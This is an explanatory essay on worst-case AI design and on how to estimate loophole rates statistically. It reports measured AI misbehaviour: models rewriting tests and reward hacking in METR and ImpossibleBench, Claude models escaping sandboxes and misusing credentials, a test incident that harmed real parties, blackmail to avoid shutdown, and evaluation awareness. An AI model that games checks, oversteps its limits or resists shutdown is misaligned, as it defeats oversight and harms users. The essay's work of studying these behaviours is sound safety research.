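Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5 percent, objects to borrowing rules from computer security. In security, if a defence blocks 99 percent of new attacks, attackers switch to the other 1 percent, and soon the defence blocks almost nothing. But if a training technique produces an AI with acceptable values 99 percent of the time, Pope considers the problem nearly solved, because the training process isn't an adversary that will adapt to defeat the technique.

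Shlegeris had made a similar point after noticing that he had been getting it wrong himself. Gradient descent "isn't trying to kill you", so what matters is how common dangerous models are among those that could survive training, not just whether they exist. But if training produces a misaligned AI, that AI will look for whatever its overseers have missed, and blocking only some of its options achieves very little.

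The cryptographer's "for all attacks" suits cases where an adversary searches for a flaw, but not cases where a flaw arises by chance. Suppose a misaligned model has 1,000 ways to do harm and its overseers have blocked 999. If it searches well, it has a high chance of finding the one they missed and doing harm. Suppose instead that one in 1,000 of the models that training might produce is dangerous and would pass every check. If all of them are equally likely, a single training run has a 0.1 percent chance of producing a dangerous one.

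Pope's critics replied that the intelligence is inside the system, so designers have to ask what happens when the AI starts thinking about their safeguards. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but argued that developers should aim for training that doesn't create one. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky has the same aim but thinks it is much harder to achieve.

Another reply doesn't require anyone to have hostile intentions. Suppose developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving. Training then favours any change that reduces the penalty, whether the model behaves better or misbehaves in ways the monitor can't see. Training can therefore lead a model to exploit gaps in a safeguard. How often this happens is an empirical question, and Pope could be right that it is rare. His objection weakens the argument for assuming the worst about what training produces,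 but not the argument for assuming the worst when deciding how to contain a model that may already be misaligned.

### Working out the decision

These disputes are easier to follow with the decision written out. Let p be the probability of a serious loss with an ordinary design, and q the probability with a worst-case design. Let L be the size of the loss and C the extra cost of the worst-case design. Its expected benefit is (p − q)L, so it pays when

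(p − q)L > C.

If C is 10 and L is 1,000 in the same unit, the design is worth using only if it reduces the risk of disaster by more than one percentage point. A reduction from 3 percent to 1 percent is worth 20, which is more than C. A reduction from 90 percent to 89.5 percent is worth 5, which is less. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely can therefore have a better reason to follow the rule than someone who is almost sure disaster will happen.

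NASA's practice makes sense under this inequality. Arbital imagines a probe that costs $100 million. If fixing the planetary bug costs $1,000, the fix is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of losing the probe by more than one in 100,000. Arbital concedes that fixing every exotic bug might be a poor investment for a word processor not used for anything critical, and that its developers might wait for a customer to complain. If the word processor's worst crash would cost $10,000, a $1,000 fix would have to lower the risk of that crash by more than ten percentage points to be worthwhile.

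Many proponents believe that the loss from a misaligned AI would be enormous. If L is 1,000,000, a reduction of just over 0.001 percentage points in its probability justifies a cost of 10. But a loss that large would also justify almost any other measure with a slight chance of helping, and no developer can afford them all. Herley raises the same problem about untestable security advice, since no one with a limited budget can accept all of it.

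It also matters whether a precaution takes effort once or repeatedly, as in Herley's contrast between verifying a program and following password rules. Christiano's research would be mostly a one-time effort if it produced a simple algorithm. An AI that has to wait for approval of each new kind of plan would keep causing delays for as long as it was used.

### If no worst-case design is available

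The calculation so far depends on developers being able to choose a worst-case design. In the comments on Christiano's post, one person noted that most possible bridge designs would fall down, yet you could reliably win money by betting that finished bridges will stand. Another replied that this works only if somebody can sketch a bridge that won't fall over, "which is not the situation we are currently in".

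Without a design, developers can only pay for research that might find one. If the research costs C and succeeds with probability r, and using the design then costs nothing extra, the research pays when

r(p − q)L > C.

If r is 25 percent, Christiano's lower estimate, and C and L stay the same, the design would have to reduce the risk by more than four percentage points instead of one. If r is 50 percent, his higher estimate, the threshold is two points. For a complete worst-case design, r must be lower than he estimated, because he was estimating the chance of something less demanding.

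If no such design is possible, r is zero, and the research is worth only what people learn from it. Christiano thinks they could learn a lot. If every method fails, he tries to combine the failure stories into a general account of why alignment might be impossible, which he counts as a second way for his work to succeed.

The rule can also lead to the conclusion that nobody should build the system. Arbital calls security that would stop a superintelligence from getting what it wants "unobtainable", so it emphasizes not creating a hostile one. It adds that a security professional asked for an operating system that nobody could hack for a century, with the fate of the world at stake, should answer, "Please don't have the fate of the world depend on that."

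In that case, C includes all the benefits people give up. If an AI would bring benefits worth 200, and abandoning it would remove the risk, abandoning it is worthwhile only if p is above 20 percent. If a competitor then builds a similar AI anyway, the developer has given up the benefits and may have barely reduced the risk. For this reason, Christiano rejects methods that would make an AI uncompetitive, as well as methods that might make it dangerous.

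### If it displaces cheaper safeguards

Worst-case design may also compete with ordinary safeguards for the same people and money. Suppose a company can pay for ordinary safeguards (monitoring and restricted access), a worst-case project, both, or neither. The figures in this table are invented, and the possible loss is again 1,000.

| Choice | Cost | Chance of the loss | Expected total cost | Total cost if the loss happens |
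|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 10% | 100 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary safeguards | 10 | 4% | 50 | 1,010 |
| Worst-case project | 10 | 6% | 70 | 1,010 |
| Both | 20 | 3.5% | 55 | 1,020 |

The p in the inequality has to be the risk under the best alternative to worst-case design. Compared with doing nothing, the worst-case project is worth funding, because it costs 10 and reduces the expected loss by 40. But ordinary safeguards also cost 10 and reduce the loss by 60. Once the company has them, adding the project costs another 10 and reduces the loss by only 5 more. Proponents who compare worst-case design with doing nothing will therefore make it look better than it is.

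With different figures, doing both would be better. Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano wants to drop other safeguards. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter. So he wanted people to do theoretical and practical work at the same time, and expected the practical work to need far more investment eventually.

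The last column of the table shows how the cost calculation differs from maximin, the rule in decision theory of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The loss is possible under every option, and money spent on preventing it would make that outcome slightly worse, so the best choice under maximin is to do neither.

If the worst-case project instead removed the risk entirely, then under maximin it would be worth any price below 1,000, even if the original risk was one in a million and the expected loss only 0.001. If even a tiny risk remained, the project would be worth nothing. Herley's proof implies that no observation can show that the risk is exactly zero, so maximin is a poor basis for the design rule despite the similar name.

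A proponent may object that nobody knows p or q. Arbital's doubts about limiting an AI's power are a good reason not to set p close to zero, but they are no reason to set it close to 100 percent or to assume that q is much lower. People can still act on rough estimates. If you think a worst-case design is equally likely to reduce the risk by zero, one or five percentage points, the average reduction is two points, which is worth 20 in the original example and justifies a cost of 10. If you later learn that the reduction is zero, you should drop the design.

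### Facts that could defeat the rule

The rule would fail most simply if worst-case designs failed about as often as ordinary ones under similar conditions, since the extra resources they require would be wasted. This could happen if the additional checks introduced loopholes of their own, or if designers trusted the design so much that they neglected monitoring.

The rule would also lose its justification if ordinary designs turned out to be safe enough. Exploits might be rare, patches might hold, or people might survive a serious exploit and repair the system, as they do with web browsers. The first two findings would lower p and the third would lower L. None of these findings would refute the strong claim, which allows any delay before the fatal loophole appears, but a developer choosing a design for the next five years could reasonably act on them.

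The comparison with the space probe could fail separately, because it assumes that a failure under bizarre conditions reveals a flaw that also matters under normal ones. Researchers could test this by putting many AI systems through bizarre scenarios and checking whether those that fail also do worse in ordinary use. If they did no worse, fixing these failures would protect people only under bizarre conditions, and its value would depend on how likely those conditions are.

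A convincing argument that no competitive AI can meet the worst-case standard would defeat the rule as a guide to building AI, even if the strong claim is true, though it might strengthen the case for not building AI. The rule could still be worth following if the strong claim is false, provided it prevents a modest number of disasters with little sacrifice.

Proponents who offer worst-case design as advice instead of a prediction therefore don't have to defend the strong claim, but they still have to estimate the risk of an ordinary design, p, and of a worst-case design, q. Anyone who recommends worst-case design because of the difference between p and q has to be willing to revise both estimates as people find exploits or fail to find them.

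## How should observed loophole rates change the claim?

A proponent who agrees to revise an estimate needs a rule for how much to revise it. The rule starts from a loophole rate, which is the number of exploits observed divided by the number of opportunities to exploit a loophole, under stated test conditions. A list of exploits isn't enough without a count of opportunities, because a hundred exploits could come from two hundred trials or a hundred million.

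The observed loophole rate also depends on what counts as an opportunity. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small language models trained to refuse them. For one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, the most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one answer was harmful for 74 percent of requests. The second figure is more relevant if an attacker can repeat a request.

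### Seven failures out of ten

Suppose a proponent of the graded claim says that each design of a certain kind, used with today's agents, has a 95 percent chance of failing because of an unforeseen exploit within a year. A critic says 50 percent. Researchers follow ten such designs for a year, and seven fail.

If each design fails independently with probability p, the chance of exactly seven failures is

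120 × p⁷ × (1 − p)³,

where 120 is the number of ways to pick which seven fail. This comes to 1.05 percent if p is 0.95 and 11.7 percent if p is 0.5. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 11 to 1 in the critic's favour. Someone who began with even odds between the two figures should now give the proponent's about 8 percent.

Even a failure rate of 70 percent counts against a pessimist who predicted 95 percent, because that prediction implies nine or ten failures in ten trials and makes three survivors unlikely. Eight failures would have favoured the pessimist by only 1.7 to 1, and ten by 613 to 1.

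The result also depends on which rival the proponent is compared with. Against an optimist who gave each design a 10 percent chance of failing, the same seven failures in ten designs favour the proponent by about 1,200 to 1. Both estimates could still be wrong. Someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would now give an eleventh design a (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 67 percent, chance of failing.

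None of this changes the strong claim, because the three surviving designs may still fail later. A proponent can also switch to "95 percent within ten years", but that is a new claim and requires new data. The calculation is also weak because it assumes that the designs fail independently. If all ten rely on the same filter, a single exploit may defeat several of them, so the ten results provide less evidence than ten independent results would.

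### No failures in 10,000 trials

Now suppose that testers put an agent through 10,000 trials and find no exploit. If the chance of an exploit in each trial is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 10,000 trials the result is 3 in 10,000. At any higher rate, a clean run this long would happen less than 5 percent of the time, so statisticians call the figure a 95 percent upper bound. It still allows 300 exploits in a million uses. To bring the bound down to one exploit per million uses, the testers would need three million clean trials.

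The bound is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the data, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. So a proponent who quotes the 300 as a forecast misuses the bound, and so does a critic who reports the rate as zero.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a failure-free test shows about software that controls aircraft or trains. Suppose the software has run for a time t₀ without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it. They calculated that the chance of it running for a further time t without failing is

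t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The software therefore has only an even chance of running for as long again without failing. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would require observing it for a billion failure-free hours first, which is about 114,000 years. Engineers set targets of this size. The most quoted one for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, which still leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about a one in ten chance of such a failure within 30 years.

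With trials in place of hours, 10,000 clean trials give an agent only about a 1 percent chance of getting through the next million without an exploit. The chance is this low because the formula starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely. Testers with a good reason to expect a low rate would get a higher chance, but most of their confidence would then come from that reason. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins. The same is true of a pessimist who predicts events far rarer than the tests can detect.

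Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less. In test data from a command and control system, total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the frequent faults first, so the remaining ones are rarer. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

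A repair may also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence that it hadn't except to run the software for a long time afterwards. Developers who patch an agent after an exploit therefore can't just add the clean trials from before the patch to those after it. Barnett and colleagues disagree with Arbital's heroin story about whether patches hold, and the need for new trials after each patch makes that question slow to settle.

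### Forecasting failures before they happen

The 3/n bound uses only whether each trial failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from a small test by measuring how close each query came to causing a failure. It estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but in a large deployment the risk comes mainly from the few highest, so the paper studies how the highest ones grow with the number of queries.

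They converted each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and took the ten highest scores in the test. They then fitted a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of n, where one query in n scores at least that high. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger n.

Suppose, for example, that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved from −8 to −4, and on a straight line it halves again with every further tenfold increase in n. One query in 10,000 should therefore reach 10⁻², and one in 100,000 should reach 10⁻¹. The testers would almost certainly have seen no failure in their 1,000 queries, yet they could forecast that a deployment of 100,000 would include a query that elicits the failure about one time in ten.

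Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they went from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error across the main set of forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the probability, which is the more dangerous mistake, 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

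They also forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under the worst of many thousands of system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). The forecasts were off by five percentage points on average, though a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

These forecasts were about failures that had not yet appeared, and a larger sample could have refuted them. They come close to what Barnett asked of MIRI. But they reach at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and they assume that queries in deployment resemble those in the test and that attackers don't adapt to the model. They also extend the evidence only to more uses of the same model, whereas the strong claim is about more capable models.

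Researchers have since found ways to measure much rarer outputs. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, sampled from the altered version, and then corrected for the alteration. An answer a thousand times as likely from the altered version as from the original counts as a thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They also found that innocuous rewordings of a query could change its probability by several orders of magnitude, so a rate measured on one wording may be a poor estimate for another.

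*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates probabilities as low as one in a billion. Direct sampling would have needed about 100 billion runs to estimate such a probability with a standard error of 10 percent, so the researchers trained an altered copy of the model to produce the event often. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they tested events rarer than one in ten million. With 128 samples from the copy, 95 percent of the estimates typically fell within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. Most of the events were the appearance of a chosen word or word fragment, so the researchers could work out the true probability independently. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly shifts sampling towards unfinished answers that seem, from the model's internal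 activity, more likely to end in the failure. This method doesn't need an altered copy.

Estimates of very low rates need care. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that some earlier methods return exactly zero for the rarest outputs, because their search never finds an input that triggers one. They argue that the choice of method should depend on whether overestimating or underestimating is worse. In their experiments on very small models, a method that tended to overestimate could perform better than the others when they penalised underestimates heavily.

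All these methods require someone to specify the failure beforehand, so they can't measure unforeseen failures. Even when a failure is specified, the search may miss some of the ways it can happen. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't recover those that its search signal systematically misses, and that the results of their check on an estimate's quality can still look good when this happens.

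### Estimating the chance of a new kind of exploit

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a way to estimate the chance of seeing something new while they were breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. In the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next trial shows a new kind of exploit is roughly

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of trials).

If 10,000 trials produce 60 exploits of 14 kinds, with at most one exploit per trial, and five of the kinds appear only once, the estimated chance that the next trial will show a new kind is 5 in 10,000. Exactly five of the trials show a kind of exploit that is absent from all the others, so a trial picked at random has a 5 in 10,000 chance of being one of them. Almost the same is true of the next trial, which is compared with 10,000 other trials instead of 9,999.

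If each of the 14 kinds had instead appeared several times, the overall exploit rate could still be 60 in 10,000, but the estimated chance of a new kind would be close to zero. The argument for worst-case design concerns unforeseen loopholes, so a proponent should care more about the number of kinds seen only once than about the total number of exploits. A thousand exploits of one known loophole would be evidence that developers have failed to fix it, but very little evidence that unknown loopholes remain.

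Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought this estimate to software testing from ecology, where biologists use it to judge how many species a survey has missed. He applied it to fuzzers, which test a program by running it on many generated inputs, and treated each path an input can take through the code as a species. He ran a fuzzer called AFL on a widely used library for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the estimated chance was about 0.8 in a million.

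The program never crashed, so an estimate based only on crashes would have been zero, which is less informative than the 3/n bound. But an input that causes the first crash also counts as a new species, so the chance of a crash can't be higher than the chance of a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) also describes using the estimate as an upper limit on the chance of an error when testers have found none. Contrary to a famous remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, Böhme concludes that testing can show the absence of bugs with a certain likelihood, but only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate.

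The way testers count can distort the estimate. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) describe an imaginary program whose hundredth run enters a rarely visited region and touches more than a thousand pieces of code for the first time. The number of pieces seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by 100 runs gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one piece seen only once. There are three, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, this method's median error was a fifth of the usual method's. An AI agent might likewise discover several tricks in one long session, so testers should count the sessions in which such tricks appear rather than the tricks themselves.

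The estimate is harder to apply to AI. Software can record which path an input took, but there is no agreed list of kinds of exploit. In the heroin story, someone would have to decide whether giving people cocaine is a new kind of exploit or the old one with a different drug. Finer categories produce more kinds seen only once, which raises the estimate, so the testers should fix the categories before they look at the results. The upper limit also fails if the person or system sorting the trials classifies an exploit as ordinary behaviour.

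### When the searcher becomes more capable

The calculations so far assume that the next trial will be like the earlier ones. Suppose a loophole takes 20 steps, and an agent trying to use it gets each step right half the time. The agent succeeds in about one attempt in a million, so 10,000 trials will almost certainly not reveal the loophole. A later agent that gets each step right 90 percent of the time succeeds in 12 percent of attempts.

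All three worked examples fail here. The clean test of the first agent gave an upper bound of 300 exploits per million uses, but the second agent would produce about 120,000 per million if it tried every time. The Good–Turing estimate gave no warning either, because the exploit had never appeared. And if seven in ten designs failed against last year's agents, the failure rate against newer agents could still be different.

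Software testers have met a milder version of this problem. Many fuzzers, including AFL, keep the inputs that reached new code and build later inputs from them, so they get better at finding a particular error over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk for such fuzzers. An engineer who stopped when the estimate reached an acceptable level might have needed to test for orders of magnitude longer. The image library Böhme tested may be an early example. His figures after one day imply a total of about 5,200 paths, but AFL had already found 5,392 by the end of the week.

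Böhme and colleagues developed new estimators that account for this adaptation. They could do so because they knew how the fuzzer learned and were studying it within a single test. The change from one generation of AI models to the next is larger and less well understood, and no comparable correction exists for it.

Proponents are therefore right that a low rate in weak systems doesn't guarantee a low rate in strong ones. But they can't assume the rate will rise, because a more capable system may also be better at understanding what its designers wanted. To find out whether it rises or falls, researchers have to measure it at several levels of capability under the same conditions.

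### Exploits that nobody notices

A loophole rate also depends on recognising exploits when they happen. Suppose that testers notice a fraction d of them. The chance that a trial produces an exploit they notice is then p × d, so a clean test shows only that p × d is below 3/n, and the bound on p becomes

3 / (n × d).

After 10,000 trials in which testers notice no exploits, the upper bound on the exploit rate is 6 in 10,000 if they notice half of all exploits, and 3 in 100 if they notice one in a hundred. If they have no idea what fraction they notice, they have no bound. They can estimate that fraction by planting exploits and counting how many their colleagues catch, but they can plant only exploits that somebody has thought of. Testers may notice a smaller fraction of the exploits nobody has thought of, and this method can't measure that fraction.

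Observed rates can therefore put an upper bound on the total chance of surprises, including ones nobody has described, provided that the system, the conditions and the ability to notice exploits stay much the same. Whether that bound is enough depends on how low the rate has to be. If an agent sorts holiday photographs and its owners can tolerate 300 mistakes in a million uses, 10,000 clean trials are enough, and worst-case design would probably waste money. But even three million clean trials of every new version would not be enough if one exploit in a million uses would be a catastrophe, because the bound would still allow about one exploit per million uses.

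Littlewood and Strigini describe how the British nuclear industry handled requirements that no test could confirm. Under its guidelines, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record, so they would add separate safety mechanisms. This is close to the design rule, and is justified by the limits of testing.

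## What loophole rates have been measured in recent AI systems?

Published exploit rates for recent AI systems range from below one in 10,000 to about three in four. Much of this spread comes from differences in what the testers counted and how much incentive their tests gave the model to exploit loopholes.

### Cheating on coding tasks

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an early count of runs where a model raised its score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the clock that the scoring program used. OpenAI's model o3 did this in 39 of 128 attempts (30 percent) at RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7 percent) at HCAST, a larger set of mostly software tasks. METR thought one likely reason for the difference was that the model could see the whole scoring function in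 RE-Bench.

Pooling the two sets would give a rate of just under 4 percent, far from the rate in either. A claim about o3's loophole rate therefore has to include the tasks used to measure it.

METR also asked o3 whether cheating of this kind matched what the user wanted, and o3 answered no all ten times. It seems to have understood this and cheated anyway, so understanding alone doesn't prevent exploits.

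*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating with coding tasks that no model can pass honestly. Every pass is therefore an exploit, which avoids the usual need for someone to judge each suspicious run. The researchers took tasks from two standard collections and changed the automatic tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a program that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the program to reject 7. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions and to stop and report any faulty test.

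In one study, eight models attempted 349 repairs to real software and 103 self-contained programming puzzles, each in two versions. In the first version, a single test expected a wrong answer. In the second, two tests expected different answers to the same question. GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the software repairs in the first version and 54 percent in the second. On the first version of the puzzles, where it had no tools, it cheated on only three of the 103 (2.9 percent).

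Some models rewrote the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others left the tests alone but wrote a program that gave the wrong answer only during testing, or that answered differently the second time it received the same question. Others redefined when two values count as equal.

These rates apply only to tasks with no honest way to pass. If one ordinary task in 1,000 had a contradictory test, and GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of those, faulty tests would lead to about 8 cheats in 10,000 tasks. Models also cheat on tasks that they could do honestly. Zhong and colleagues had other AI models check successful attempts at the original tasks, then read a sample of the attempts that those models flagged and found that most were cheats.

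The checkers also missed many cheats. They caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheats on the impossible puzzles, but only 42 to 65 percent on the impossible software repairs. In one case they missed, Claude Opus 4.1 had justified its change by saying it preserved compatibility with older versions of the software.

The results support a high graded estimate for 2025 coding agents facing an impossible task. They give no particular support to the strong claim, because people who expect developers to fix such problems also expect the problems to appear first. Stronger models generally cheated more in these tests, although newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Separating the effects of capability and training takes a controlled experiment, because comparing finished models can't do it.

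### Rates across successive Claude models

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major Claude release, describing the model's abilities and risks. For Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026, Anthropic used automatic summaries to review several hundred thousand training records. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of online notes on the card, the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05 percent of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 percent. The model used internet access to download data that let it take a shortcut on its task.

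Those rates would mean about 150 attempts and 30 successes in 300,000 episodes. Reviewers checking a sample of 1,000 episodes would probably have missed the behaviour. Low rates also matter more during training than in ordinary use, because training can reinforce an unnoticed shortcut that earns a high score, making the model more likely to take it again.

*Section 4a*, a second set of notes on the card, adds that Anthropic flagged about 0.2 percent of training episodes for access escalation, in which the model gains more access to a computer than the task allows. In tests for cheating, however, Mythos Preview cheated less than all previous models, both on impossible coding problems and on tasks using a graphical interface.

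A much higher rate came from a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5, a later model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), and that its actions affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent.

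AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. We can therefore infer little from the rate about ordinary customers, but it is still strong evidence for a graded claim about capable agents working under those conditions. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default. This change follows the spirit of the design rule, because it removes an opportunity instead of relying on the model not to take it.

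Anthropic also tests its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit which files and networks an agent can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), a Help Net Security article, reports the November 2026 results. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2.

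Over the same period, Claude models became better at finding security flaws. In another Anthropic test, Pogorelec reports, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3 percent with its safeguards turned off. Mythos 5.2 was better than Opus 5.5 at finding flaws but no more likely to exploit one in the sandbox test. This counts against the prediction that exploit rates would rise with each more capable model.

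These rates don't refute the strong claim, which allows the fatal exploit to come from any later model. Even 3.1 percent would be too high for some uses. If an agent faced 100 such temptations and its choices were independent, it would have about a 96 percent chance of giving in at least once. Test awareness (a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being evaluated) is another reason for caution. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that test awareness had shaped a choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5.

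Later in November, Anthropic published figures that look much worse. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives models routine work in weakened sandboxes, with something outside the sandbox that would help them finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) gives the range as 21 to 32 percent, but reports that the models misused what they found at a rate of only 0.6 to 1.6 percent.

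These figures don't contradict the 3.1 percent, because reaching outside a sandbox, using a file found there and misusing it are different events. A critic could accurately quote the lowest figure and a proponent the highest. They need to agree on which event counts as the exploit before using such a test to settle a forecast.

Siren has 26 environments, and a single misuse in 26 runs would be a rate of 3.8 percent, so a misuse rate of 0.6 percent must come from repeated runs in the same environments. Repeated runs make the estimate for those environments more precise, but they provide less evidence about misuse in a sandbox with a different kind of weakness.

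Anthropic also monitors models in use. Its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 reported a group of unwanted actions, all aimed at finishing the user's task, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. A completion is one piece of model output, and the model has little reason to cheat in most of them. A rate just under 0.01 percent would still mean nearly 10,000 such actions in every 100 million completions.

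### What happens after a patch

Arbital's heroin story predicts that a system will move to a neighbouring loophole when its designers block the first. Confirming this requires evidence that the system uses the second loophole more after the first is closed, because it may have been using the second all along.

ImpossibleBench comes close to testing this. It made the tests read-only, so models could no longer pass by rewriting them but could still cheat in other ways. Before that change, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50 percent of the software repairs with contradictory tests, and at least 79 percent of the cheats by Claude models involved rewriting tests. If that share holds for Opus 4.1 and the model didn't switch to other methods, its cheating rate should fall to about 10 percent. If it always switched, the rate should stay at 50 percent.

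Zhong and colleagues found read-only tests particularly effective against models like Opus 4.1, so the model can't have found a replacement cheat every time. This weakens the heroin story as a description of that model. The result still fits Arbital's conditions, because the story is about a system that searches for whatever meets its criterion, and Opus 4.1 may not have searched very hard. OpenAI's models already used a wider range of cheats. Each of the four kinds made up more than 14 percent of the cheats by both GPT-5 and o3, so blocking one kind left these models with three others they already used.

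Hiding the tests altogether brought successful cheating close to zero for all the models. This is more like storing a password as a one-way hash, because the designer no longer assumes that the model will leave the tests alone. But the models also did worse on the original, honest tasks when they couldn't see the tests, which is a drawback of the safer design.

Other patches changed only the instructions or gave the model an honest way out. These are the cheating rates on tasks with contradictory tests:

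| Patch | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Puzzles | o3 | Above 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | Software repairs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Software repairs | Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | Software repairs | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | Software repairs | o3 | 49% | 12% |

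Stricter instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on puzzles but reduced its cheating on software repairs much less. The option to ask for a human worked well for both OpenAI models and much less well for Opus 4.1. A developer who tested either fix on only one model or one kind of task would have badly misjudged its effect elsewhere. This supports Littlewood and Strigini's advice to start new trials after a fix, and suggests that each new model and type of work also needs its own trials.

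Siren's patches were also incomplete. O'Rahilly and Kaviani reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96 percent with simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a way to report holes. A 96 percent reduction would bring a model that reached outside in 32 percent of cases down to about 1.3 percent. Many companies would find that improvement cheap and worthwhile. A proponent of worst-case design would point out that most of these measures still depend on the model's cooperation.

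### Patching the model itself

Developers can also patch a model by training it further. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this with older Claude models that sometimes blackmailed people in fictional dilemmas, for example to avoid being shut down. The experiments tested whether a fix for one failure carries over to others, a question that also applies to coding loopholes.

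On one test, training on examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas lowered the blackmail rate from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the ethical reasoning behind the behaviour, the rate fell to 3 percent. The researchers then trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas of their own, a task less like the test. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this material improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of material that closely imitated the test.

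The two kinds of training differed more on other tests. Training on cases like the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits of the model's behaviour, while the broader training improved the audit results too. The first result is what one would expect from Arbital's argument, since a narrow patch fixed the listed failure and left others unfixed. The second counts against the more general claim that every patch only moves the problem. A proponent should therefore give separate probabilities for narrow and broad patches. The audits use scenarios that people thought of, so a good audit score is still weak evidence about failures nobody has imagined.

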